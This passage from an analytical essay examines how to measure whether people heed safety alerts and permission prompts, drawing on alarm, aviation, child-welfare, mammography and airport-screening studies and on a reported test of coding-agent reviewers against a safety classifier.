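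*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) measured this kind of adaptation in the laboratory. In the experiment, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant where an alarm flagged containers that might hold a faulty product. The alarm caught 80% of the faulty containers and falsely flagged 40% of the good ones. The experimenters randomly assigned the students to five groups and varied only the share of containers that were faulty, so that the alarm's precision, the share of alarms that were correct, was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. The students could not check whether an alarm was right. In the second half of the experiment, the group with 10% precision acted on about 16% of alarms, while the groups with 70% and 90% acted on almost all of them.

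Kitagawa's method would attribute this difference to the wrong cause. The students could not tell real alarms from false ones, so *m* and *d* should have been about equal within each group, at roughly 84% for the lowest precision and close to zero for the highest. When *m* equals *d*, the trigger's part is zero, and the people's part accounts for the entire difference of more than 80 points. But the people in the groups differed only by chance, and the alarm's precision had changed their behaviour.

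Ignoring the alarms was often a sensible choice. Students lost as many points for missing a fault as for intervening needlessly, so when fewer than half of the alarms were right, the best strategy was to ignore them all. Of the 35 students whose alarms had a precision of 50% or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, another 16 acted on some alarms and not others, and the remaining three acted on nearly all.

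In a second experiment, 80 other students could check each alarm, which took about eight seconds away from another task. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Students with the least precise alarms checked nearly all of them and made the right decision on 98% of alarms at 10% precision and 95% at 30%. Students with more precise alarms were right less often (82% at 70% precision and 87% at 90%) because they acted on many alarms without checking. Most students kept checking even when it took about 14 seconds. But the result depended on workload, and changed when a fourth experiment added another task.

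Being able to check alerts may also explain why the cry-wolf effect does not always appear at work. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar tracks around 497 alerts that warned controllers of a possible conflict between aircraft. Of these, 47% were false, but controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to miss true ones or respond to them late. Controllers can see the traffic for themselves, and they often acted before the alert came. However, the study compared only five facilities, so it could have missed a modest effect.

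Results for drivers are also mixed. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports that false alarms made drivers less likely to heed collision warnings in some simulator studies, while in others drivers responded similarly at different false alarm rates. In the paper's own second experiment, participants ignored both reliable and unreliable warnings. An analyst therefore has to measure adaptation for the mechanism in question rather than correct for it with a standard figure from the literature.

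### Compliance and reliance

An override log also misses changes in how much people rely on a safety mechanism, because it records only their compliance. Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* defines *compliance* as acting as a warning advises when it sounds, and *reliance* as taking no precautions while the warning is silent. A developer who reads every command relies little on the safety classifier, while one who reads only the commands it blocks relies on it completely.

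The distinction matters most when a company moves a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the mechanism trigger more often, so it misses less but usually raises more false alarms. People may then comply with warnings less because many are false, and rely on silence more because it is a better sign of safety. The override rate would show the fall in compliance but not the rise in reliance, even though greater reliance makes each remaining miss more dangerous.

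Reliance can fall when a mechanism misses more faults. When students in the second experiment could check, they left far fewer of the cases that raised no alarm unchecked if 7% of those cases were faulty than if 2% were. Manzey and colleagues found no sign that false alarms reduced reliance, but they cite other experiments in which false alarms did. To measure reliance in the workplace, an analyst has to record how often people inspect or stop an action that did not trigger the mechanism.

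### Pilots respond differently to different encounters

The override-rate equation has another weakness, which does not depend on learning. It uses a single *m* for all warranted triggers and a single *d* for all unwarranted ones, but people respond differently to different situations.

*A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories* (Londner and Moss, 2017) examined 80,955 encounters in which the first advisory was to climb or descend. Radars near large American airports recorded them between 2008 and 2016. The study counted a pilot as responding if the aircraft reached at least 400 feet per minute in the advised direction within 15 seconds. This standard is lenient, since the advisories call for 1,500 feet per minute, but pilots met it in only 56% of encounters.

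Londner and Moss then fitted a Bayesian network, a model that shows which variables help predict which others. In the version they chose, five features of the encounter directly predicted whether the pilot responded: whether the advisory reversed the aircraft's vertical direction, whether the two aircraft were approaching parallel runways, whether the advisory was to climb or descend, the horizontal distance between the aircraft, and the aircraft's vertical speed. Given these five, aircraft type and airspace class added nothing to the prediction.

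Reversals and parallel approaches had the most influence. Londner and Moss's results give these approximate response rates.

| | Parallel approach | Other encounters |
|---|---:|---:|
| Advisory reverses the vertical direction | 7% | 47% |
| Advisory does not reverse it | 82% | 68% |

The 7% is not surprising, because a pilot about to land who receives a "Climb" advisory would have to abandon the landing, often with the other aircraft in plain sight. American pilots may also decline an advisory if they can see the other aircraft and be sure of staying clear of it. The definition of a response probably explains much of the 82%. A pilot who is already descending at 500 feet per minute when told to descend counts as responding even if they do nothing.

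The overall response rate can therefore change even if pilots respond to each kind of encounter as before. Parallel approaches made up 32% of the encounters. If that share fell by half and pilots' behavior stayed the same, the overall rate would rise by almost 3 percentage points.

The same problem affects the split between the trigger's effect and the human response. In the earlier example, *m* rose from 30% to 40%, and the split attributed that rise to people. But the improved trigger may have begun to detect dangerous cases that are harder to recognise, and people may have overridden those more often while treating the familiar ones as before. An analyst can apply Kitagawa's method to smaller groups, such as warranted reversals and warranted non-reversals, but only if the log records the features that define them.

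Londner and Moss also tested whether an average response rate is enough to estimate collision risk. They simulated almost four million dangerous encounters with several models of pilot behaviour. In one, pilots responded to 86% of all advisories. In another, the overall average was the same, but pilots responded to 66% of climb and descend advisories and 100% of the rest. A third replaced the flat 66% with a probability calculated for each encounter. The estimated risk of a near collision rose with each step, although the average response rate stayed the same. Pilots were less likely to respond in the encounters where responding would have helped most. Two airlines with the same override rate could therefore face quite different risks.

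### Changing one thing at a time

An experiment can show how a change in the trigger affects people's behavior if nothing else changes with it. A company that introduces a stricter classifier and a redesigned prompt on the same day will not know which one changed the override rate. It can separate the two effects by randomly assigning users to four groups that run at the same time, one for each combination of old or new classifier and old or new prompt. Releasing the changes a few months apart would be less reliable, because other changes, such as new users or a new model, could distort the comparison.

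The company should randomise by person, not by individual case. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, discuss a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that gave a judge a risk score for defendants in even-numbered cases and withheld it in odd-numbered ones. This design assumes that seeing a score in one case does not affect the judge's decision in the next. But Raji and Liu explain that people may follow a tool more if they see it in more of their cases, and less if it flags too many cases for them to handle or if they see it make mistakes.

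The second of these, which Raji and Liu call a capacity constraint, can be written as

chance of following the next alert = *b* − *f*(share of earlier cases with an alert)

where *b* is the person's starting point and *f* increases with the number of alerts. Take an invented version in which *b* is 90% and each additional percentage point of cases with alerts lowers the chance by half a point. If the tool flags 40% of cases, people settle at 70%. In a trial that hides the tool in a random half of the cases, they see alerts in only 20% of them and settle at 80%. The trial would overstate how often people follow the alerts by 10 points.

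An analyst can measure the cry-wolf effect directly by assigning thresholds to people at random. Suppose a classifier scores each command from 0 to 1. Half of the developers get prompts for commands above 0.6, and the other half only for commands above 0.8. Commands above 0.8 trigger the mechanism in both groups, so the analyst can compare their responses to the same kind of trigger. If developers with the lower threshold override 40% of the warranted prompts above 0.8, and the others override 30%, the extra prompts have raised the override rate for those warranted prompts by 10 percentage points.

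The experiment also shows what the extra prompts achieve. Suppose each group has 100 dangerous commands scoring above 0.8 and 30 scoring between 0.6 and 0.8. Suppose also that developers with the lower threshold stop 60% of both, or 78 commands in total, while developers with the higher threshold stop 70 of the 100 and get no prompts for the other 30. The lower threshold is then safer despite its effect on people's attention, unless developers in the other group catch at least eight of the 30 unaided.

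Randomised thresholds are best kept to the range where experts disagree about the right setting, or to a simulator. A hospital should not silence its most serious alerts for a random half of its doctors, and nobody should randomly silence collision warnings on real flights.

Official rules sometimes create a similar comparison by accident. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges who received an algorithm's recommendation in some cases but not in others. In marginal cases, a recommendation for lenient bail increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. Albright's explanation is that a mistake harms a judge less when the judge can point to a recommendation. This effect is separate from that of the prediction itself, so a mechanism that starts recommending an action instead of showing only a score could change people's decisions even if its predictions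 stay the same.

### Staggered rollouts

People adapt over weeks or months, so a single comparison may come too early to show the change. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of tools that help people make decisions and found that only 51 (19%) dealt with changes in behaviour as people got used to the tool.

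Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial in which some people always have the tool, some never have it, some start using it at different times, and some lose it at different times. They call this a stepped double wedge. The table gives invented results for the eighth week of such a trial.

| Group | Correct decisions in week 8 |
|---|---:|
| Never had the tool | 70% |
| Got the tool this week | 80% |
| Have had the tool since week 1 | 76% |
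| Had the tool until last week | 66% |

The *immediate effect* is the gain for people using the tool for the first time, 80% − 70%, or +10 points. The *habituation effect* is the difference between long-time and new users, 76% − 80%, or −4 points. These add up to the *global effect* of +6 points, which is all that an ordinary trial comparing users with non-users would measure. The *skilling effect* is the difference between people who have just lost the tool and those who never had it, 66% − 70%, or −4 points. A negative value suggests that people have lost some of their own skill.

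A negative habituation effect could mean that people have started to ignore the tool or to follow it blindly. Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviews to find out which. With a safety mechanism, the analyst can also check the two response rates, because ignoring the mechanism raises *m* and following it blindly lowers *d*.

To compare two versions of a trigger, a company could start everyone on the old version, move randomly chosen groups to the new one on different dates, and later return some of those groups to the old one. People who have not yet switched show what would have happened without the change. If *m* drifts upward after each group's switching date, adaptation to the new trigger explains the rise much better than a busy month that affected everyone.

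The full design needs many people, because a trial with eight periods has 16 groups and each group must be large enough to give a usable average. Wang and Baiocchi suggest that a small trial may do better with only the two groups that always or never have the tool. Their method assumes that the tool stays fixed during the trial and that one person's experience does not affect another's decisions. The second assumption is doubtful in a hospital ward, where doctors complain to each other about the alerts.

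### Child-welfare screeners and a faulty score

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, showed child-protection workers false risk scores, which researchers could not ethically have done on purpose. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used the fault to study whether people notice when an algorithm is wrong.

Workers on the county's hotline decide whether a report of possible abuse or neglect should be investigated. Since August 2016, a tool has given them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on government records about the family. The tool flags a case for mandatory investigation if the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home scores 18 or more. A worker then needs a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation. The investigation is the protective action, and closing a flagged case without one is an override.

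The fault made some database queries wrongly return zero, so the tool sometimes showed the wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores workers should have seen and compared them with the workers' decisions. They excluded cases in which workers had no choice or saw no score, which left 27,575 records of children from 11,802 calls between January 2015 and December 2017.

The tool changed which cases workers investigated. The overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%, probably because the county had a fixed number of investigators, but the rate for cases whose corrected score warranted a flag rose from 58% to 71%.

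However, workers still overrode 34% of all the flags they saw and 43% of those that appeared only because of the fault. The 34% includes the mistaken flags, so workers must have overridden less than 34% of the correct ones. In the override-rate equation, *d* was 43% and *m* was below 34%, if "warranted" means that the corrected score also called for a flag. That is a weaker test than an independent judgement of the danger to the child, because the corrected score can be wrong too.

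Workers were better at noticing when a score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. The county provided services to the family after more than half of the investigations of underestimated cases, compared with 15% of the other investigations. In Meyer's terms, workers relied very little on the absence of a flag. When a case warranted a flag, they were about equally likely to investigate it whatever score they saw, even if the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

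De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest two reasons for this. The first is that workers could hear the call and look up the original records, which were often correct when the tool's inputs were wrong. Manzey's students in the second experiment could also check. The second is that the workers had learned the job before the tool existed. Workers who have never done the job without a score may check less, but we can't tell from this study whether they do.

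The fault did not affect families at random either. A false zero affects only families whose true value was something else, so the families with wrong scores differed from the rest. This difference may have affected the results. If flags caused the rise from 58% to 71%, workers should have investigated fewer of the cases that lost their flag to the fault, but they did not. Perhaps those calls contained obvious signs of danger. Some scores also differed because details of the case had changed before the recalculation, although De-Arteaga and colleagues expect that this had less effect.

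Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) reanalysed the case in a follow-up, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, using regression, which can adjust for some differences between families. They found a slight automation bias when closing a case required a supervisor's approval, but workers still overrode the tool appropriately in most cases. They also describe an earlier study of Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations containing human errors. The judges became more lenient when a recommendation for a violent offence was too low, but tended to discount recommendations that were too high. People may therefore correct errors in one direction much better than in the other, so an analyst who uses an accidental fault should report the two directions separately.

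In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2025) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in Douglas County, Colorado, which had tested its scoring tool in a randomised trial. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they often argued that the algorithm gave too much weight to a family's past. A log of scores and decisions would not have recorded these reasons. If other users behave the same way, a new threshold in the middle of the scale will mostly add triggers that people override, even if many of the new triggers are warranted.

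## Testing reviewers with cases whose right answer is known

Samples of real triggers often contain too few warranted ones to show how people treat them, and a judge has to identify those few afterwards. *Seeded cases*, which are test cases with known right answers placed among a reviewer's ordinary cases, avoid both problems. If a company plants only dangerous cases, every trigger on them is warranted, so the override rate on them is *m*, the share of warranted triggers that people override. A new threshold or classifier does not change the seeded cases, so it can affect this rate only by changing how reviewers behave.

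### Planting the cases

Many airports use seeded cases every day. In *threat image projection*, an X-ray machine adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag, usually in 1% to 4% of bags. A message appears when the screener finds the image, misses it or raises an alarm when no image was added, according to Hofer and Schwaninger's *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) report a similar test in a hospital, where they slipped 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 normal ones into the regular work of the breast-screening service.

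Seeded cases should look like real ones and vary in difficulty. Evans and colleagues chose several types of tumour and included cancers that a radiologist had overlooked on an earlier mammogram. Realism is harder to achieve in airport baggage screening. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 projected images. The screeners judged that 34% had visible flaws or showed something implausible, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for images projected onto loose items in a tray, but 8% for those projected into bags. Screeners who can recognise a fake by its flaws may get a high score without being good at finding weapons.

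A reviewer's wrong answer to a test case must also do no harm. A company testing a coding agent can change the text of the approval prompt but not the command behind it, so that approving the prompt runs nothing dangerous. Evans and colleagues kept the planted mammograms out of the official records. When airport screeners find a projected image of a weapon, they have to examine the bag again without the image, in case the bag also contains a real weapon.

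Showing seeded cases more often gives the analyst an estimate sooner, but reviewers may start to expect them. Evans and colleagues added their 100 cases over nine months, which raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%.

Reviewers can know that tests take place as long as they cannot tell which cases are tests. The radiologists had agreed in writing to take part, but the planted cases carried invented names and record numbers, and none of the radiologists reported recognising one. Secrecy is harder to keep when colleagues run the tests. *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by GAO, the US Congress's auditors, describes covert tests in which people tried to carry forbidden items past airport screeners. When an outside contractor repeated the tests at 40 airports, screeners did worse than they had when local staff ran them. Officials suspected that the local tests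 had not stayed secret, and some airports had struggled to find testers the screeners would not recognise.

Scoring reviewers requires harmless seeded cases too, because a reviewer who refuses everything will catch every dangerous one. For this reason, half of the cases Evans and colleagues used were normal. Threat image projection usually lacks this check, so it measures how many planted weapons screeners find but not how many harmless bags they stop by mistake.

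Finally, the log should label every seeded case so that analysts can exclude it from the production figures. If 10 of 10,000 real triggers are warranted, precision is 0.1%, but it will appear to be 2.1% if an analyst forgets to remove 200 dangerous seeded cases. The publisher should also report who was not tested. GAO found that nearly 14% of American airports submitted no projection results in 2013. Some had new X-ray machines that could not yet run the software, and some had old ones that could not upload the results. In October 2016, the agency in charge issued new procedures for submitting the data.

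### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

In August 2026, Anthropic published the largest test of this kind on a coding agent's permission prompts. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Anthropic then ran its auto mode classifier on the same commands.

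The testers refused 143 of the commands and the classifier blocked 937. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and that the testers refused 6 that it allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction, including the 137 commands that both rejected.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
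| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands (95% interval: 11.6% to 15.8%), so *m* was 86.4%. The classifier caught 89.0% (87% to 91%). The classifier's interval may be too narrow, because Anthropic does not report how many different commands it used. If there were only a few dozen, the classifier judged near-copies of each one many times.

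Because the testers and the classifier judged the same commands, the right comparison is a paired one. McNemar's test uses only the 806 commands on which they disagreed. If they were equally good, these should split about evenly, with roughly 403 each way. The test statistic is

(800 − 6)² ÷ (800 + 6) = 782

and anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Chance cannot explain a split of 800 to 6. The difference between the two catch rates is 75 percentage points, with an interval of about 73 to 78.

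Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands (89.6%), only six more than the classifier alone. If the two checks had been independent, testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, given their overall refusal rate of 13.6%. They refused only 5.2% of those commands, compared with 14.6% of the ones the classifier blocked. The commands that got past the classifier seem to have been harder for people to recognise too.

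The testers in this study approved most of the clearly dangerous commands, which suggests that the 97% approval rate in ordinary use is not due only to the commands being safe.

### Fatigue, habit or different people

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, although Anthropic presents the drop as people getting worse as sessions get longer.

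Suppose half of the testers are careful and refuse 29% of dangerous commands, while the other half are hasty and refuse 5%. Early in the session, the average is 17%. If the careful testers work slowly and finish before their fiftieth prompt, only hasty testers reach the later prompts, and the rate falls to 5% although nobody's behaviour has changed. The real explanation is unlikely to be this extreme, but differences between testers could easily account for some of the fall.

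To rule this out, the vendor could randomize the position of the dangerous command before each session. The analyst would then compare early and late positions only among testers who answered more than 50 prompts. The vendor could also show each tester several dangerous commands, though someone who has noticed one may be more alert for the next.

Even a real decline may come from expectation rather than fatigue. A tester who has approved 50 harmless commands has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless too. A break should relieve tiredness but do little to change that expectation, so an experiment that gives breaks to a random half of the reviewers could distinguish the two causes. The cause matters for setting work schedules. The European Union limits airport screeners to 20 minutes of inspecting X-ray images at a time, although, as *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray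 Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* points out, researchers know little about how performance changes over time.

### How far the result applies

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a command had deleted a folder. Developers protecting their own code may well refuse more commands. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which tends to make people more careful, and the commands were clearly dangerous. Users probably do worse with commands whose danger is less obvious, and Ji and colleagues' test showed that the classifier does too.

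The planted commands may also have been unusually easy for the classifier to catch. When a real agent issues a dangerous command, it is usually attempting the task, as when a clean-up deletes too much. A planted command may have nothing to do with what the user asked for, and the classifier is partly meant to detect such mismatches.

Anthropic also does not report how many harmless prompts the testers refused or how many the classifier would have blocked in the same sessions. Its earlier tests suggest that the classifier blocks few harmless actions, but those tests used different data.

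Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the study when it announced that auto mode would become the default, so it had an interest in the result. This is a reason for someone else to repeat the study, ideally with commands Anthropic did not choose. But the testers would have needed to refuse more than six times as many commands to match the classifier, and none of these weaknesses seems large enough to explain the whole gap. The finding that the classifier refused more commands than the testers is therefore much more secure than the 13.6% figure, which should not be used as an estimate of how often developers catch dangerous commands at work.

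### Why people miss rare dangers

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) first demonstrated it with people looking for tools in cluttered pictures. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists later experiments that found the same effect with letters, road hazards, baggage scans, mammograms and skin lesions.

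Evans and colleagues' mammograms are a good test of whether it affects experts at work. After the nine months, six of the hospital's 14 radiologists read all 100 cases, half of which showed cancer, in a laboratory session. Radiologists had missed 15 of the 50 cancers in the clinic. In the laboratory, all six found the same seven of those 15, and at least one of them found each of the other eight.

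A higher miss rate can arise in two ways. People may become worse at telling targets from other things, or they may demand more evidence before reporting one. Signal detection theory separates the two. If *H* is the share of targets that people report and *F* is the share of harmless cases that they report by mistake, then

discrimination: *d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

threshold: *c* = −[z(*H*) + z(*F*)] ÷ 2

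where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve. A higher *c* means that people need more evidence. Applied to the radiologists, the formulas give these results.

| | Clinic, about 1% cancers | Laboratory, 50% cancers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Normal cases reported | 20% | 27% |
| Discrimination, *d′* | 1.37 | 1.79 |
| Threshold, *c* | +0.16 | −0.28 |

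The radiologists' threshold was higher in the clinic and their discrimination was lower. The difference in prevalence may not have caused the fall in discrimination, because there were only 50 cancers and the two settings also differed in other ways. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large average shift in the threshold, of 1.8 standard deviations, but no reliable change in discrimination. The true shift may be smaller, because the less precise studies reported the largest effects and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data.

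Researchers disagree about why the misses happen. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) argues that people get used to answering "no" quickly and can correct many of their mistakes if given the chance. Other researchers found that the chance to correct mistakes did not help when the search was difficult. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 people, attributes the misses to drifting attention. Both explanations are plausible for permission prompts, which take one keystroke to approve. Letting users take back an approval within a few seconds would help if they had answered hastily, but not if their attention had drifted.

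The rarity of each individual kind of target also matters. *The ultra-rare-item effect*, by Mitroff and Biggs, analysed millions of searches. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players looking for 78 kinds of illegal item spotted 92% of those that appeared in more than 1% of cases, but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%. Similarly, a developer who is alert to deleted files could overlook a command that sends a password to a stranger.

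### Seeding changes what it measures

Seeded cases make targets less rare, so they can reduce the prevalence effect while the analyst is trying to measure it. In the experiments reported in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for the letters T and O among similar shapes. In one experiment, adding seeded trials raised the share of ordinary targets that students found from 68% to 76%. But when all the seeded trials showed the same letter, students got better at finding only that letter.

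A company that uses only file deletions as test cases may therefore make reviewers more alert to deletions and then report a catch rate that doesn't apply to anything else. It should test each kind of danger it cares about and publish the results for each.

Extra vigilance can also lead to more false alarms. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, tested whether one person who sees many seeded targets could replace the usual two readers of a mammogram. Students looked for simulated tumours, which appeared in 4% of the ordinary images. Adding seeded images raised the overall share with tumours to 44%. In the more realistic of the two experiments, the students found more targets but also raised more false alarms, and they were not convincingly better than double reading at telling images with tumours from those without. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

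Feedback to reviewers may matter too. Caruso and colleagues found a larger prevalence effect when participants learned after every trial whether they had been right, probably because nearly all the messages confirmed that there had been no target. Airport screeners get a message when they miss a projected weapon but not when they correctly clear an ordinary bag, which should, if anything, make them more cautious.

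For these reasons, a score on frequent seeded cases is best read as an upper estimate of how well reviewers detect real dangers. Airport data support this. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, studied 1,199,838 projected images seen by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, and compared the results with 1,184 covert tests using real objects. Screeners found 79% of the real objects, a lower share than of the projected images. The projections still helped identify the better screeners, since a hit rate one standard deviation higher was associated with about 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test.

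### How many seeded cases are enough

The number of cases depends on whether the aim is to judge one reviewer or a whole team. For individuals, the question is how much of the difference between two people's scores is real. *Reliability* is the share of the variation in scores that comes from true differences between people. It rises with the number of cases, *k*, according to the Spearman–Brown formula:

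reliability = *k* × *r* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*]

where *r* is the reliability of a single case. Buser and colleagues found that this formula fitted their data well. A screener needed 125 projected images, on average, for a reliability of 0.7, 214 for 0.8 and 481 for 0.9, which corresponds to an *r* of about 0.0183. The table uses that value and adds the 95% interval for a reviewer who catches 80% of the seeded cases.

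| Seeded cases per reviewer | Interval for a score of 80% | Reliability |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 49–94% | 0.16 |
| 50 | 67–89% | 0.48 |
| 100 | 71–87% | 0.65 |
| 200 | 74–85% | 0.79 |
| 500 | 76–83% | 0.90 |

Buser and colleagues consider a reliability of 0.7 enough for a first impression or for comparing groups, but recommend at least 0.8 if the result has consequences for the person. In the EU, a screener whose score is too low has to take extra training and pass a test before returning to work, so the score should meet the 0.8 threshold, which takes about 200 images. A coding-agent reviewer who answers 50 prompts a day, 2% of them seeded, would need 200 working days to see that many seeded prompts.

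These numbers also depend on how hard the cases are. The number of images needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 in the first half-year to 189 in the last, because screeners had become so good at finding the projected weapons, or so familiar with them, that their scores were bunched near the top. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90%. In a permission-prompt test with a catch rate of 14%, most reviewers' scores could instead be bunched near zero.

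A team needs far fewer cases per person. With the same 2% seeding, 20 reviewers would together see 200 cases in ten working days, enough to place a team score of 80% between about 74% and 85%. It is best to spread the cases over many reviewers, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. If each of *n* reviewers gets *k* cases, the sample is worth roughly

*n* × *k* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*]

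independent cases. With the airport's value of *r*, 200 cases are worth about 172 if 20 reviewers share them, but only about 105 if four do. By this measure, Anthropic's design of one case for each of 1,053 people is ideal for estimating an average. It is useless for deciding which of the testers was careless.

Detecting a change in a team's catch rate takes more cases than measuring the rate itself. An analyst needs about 290 seeded cases from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 70% at the usual 5% significance level. The team of 20 would see that many in 15 working days.

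### Testing people or checking procedures

Organisations that must show that people supervise their AI systems properly could use a checklist instead of such tests. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares the two approaches for the EU's AI Act, which requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. A checklist might cover whether the supervisor has been trained, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. An empirical test would record whether supervisors notice and correct the system's errors while monitoring it for a set time.

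Checklists are cheap, and an auditor can apply the same one to many organisations. Langer and colleagues warn that an organisation could pass even if its oversight is ineffective. Testing provides evidence of effectiveness, but it requires people who can design and interpret experiments, and the results may not apply to another workplace. It is also unclear how often to repeat a test after the software or the staff change.

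Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by adding a test when a checklist does not give a clear enough result. Anthropic's study shows a weakness in using the checklist first. Its testers saw every command before it ran and could refuse any of them with no effort, so the arrangement would satisfy a checklist covering those two conditions. An auditor who tested only the unclear cases would therefore have had no reason to test this one, even though the testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands.

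The checklist is better used to find arrangements that cannot work, such as a reviewer with no power to refuse, and the others can then be tested. A company that already logs its prompts can afford a team-level test with a few hundred seeded cases, though a small business with two reviewers may not be able to.

Some kinds of oversight also have no agreed right answer to test reviewers against. Reviewers who check an AI system's hiring recommendations for unfairness may disagree about what is fair, and Langer and colleagues note that different definitions of fairness can conflict. A company could still plant blatant cases, such as two applications that differ only in the applicant's name but receive different scores. The catch rate would then measure only how often reviewers catch blatant unfairness, and independent judges would need to assess the harder judgements and explain their reasons.

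## Finding out whether an override did harm

Seeded cases show how often reviewers catch planted dangers, but they can't be used to measure harm because planted dangers hurt nobody. To find out whether real overrides do harm, an analyst has to check what happened after them and estimate what would have happened if the person had accepted the protective action. The estimate is much harder because nobody can observe that outcome.

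### The missing half of the record

Suppose a hospital's doctors override 900 of 1,000 drug alerts and accept the other 100. The hospital follows up every patient and finds that harm occurred after 9 of the 900 overrides and 2 of the 100 accepted alerts.

| | Overridden alerts (900) | Accepted alerts (100) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Patients harmed without the protective action | 9 | Unknown, 0 to 100 |
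| Patients harmed with the protective action | Unknown, 0 to 900 | 2 |

Better record-keeping cannot fill in the two unknown cells, because each patient either got the original prescription or did not. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*. *Selective labels* are outcomes that an analyst can see for only some cases, because the decision under study determines which ones can be seen. Their example is bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if a judge releases the defendant.

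Doctors do not choose at random which alerts to override, so the 1% harm rate after overrides does not prove that the alerts are pointless. If doctors accept the alerts for the patients at greatest risk, harm after overrides can be rare even though the alerts prevent many injuries. For example, 30 of the 100 patients whose alerts were accepted might have come to harm if the doctors had overridden those alerts too, in which case the alerts prevented 28 injuries.

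A wrong override can also end well by luck. If a drug combination injures 1 patient in 20, 19 in 20 patients who are wrongly prescribed it will not be injured. Wong, Wright and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit*, found no adverse drug events (injuries from a drug) after 43 overridden alerts about drug combinations that patients should not normally take. With only 43 cases, the true rate could be as high as about 7%. Harm after an override also doesn't prove that the override was wrong, since the patient might have come to harm anyway.

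A company that wants to change a mechanism's threshold can check whether a stricter mechanism would have stopped actions that did damage, but not whether a looser one would have been safe on the actions that people refused. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes a lender with the same problem. The lender's records showed whether approved borrowers repaid but not whether rejected applicants would have, so it could check a model's extra rejections against real repayments, but not its extra approvals.

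### Following up overridden drug alerts

The most direct way to find out whether overrides did harm is to check what happened after them and compare those judged appropriate with the rest. Researchers at Brigham and Women's Hospital did this in six intensive care units between July 2016 and April 2017. Two pharmacists judged 2,448 overrides by criteria set in advance and found 81.6% of them appropriate. Two reviewers then looked for adverse drug events without knowing how the overrides had been judged. They found 16.5 events per 100 inappropriate overrides, about six times the rate of 2.74 per 100 for appropriate ones.

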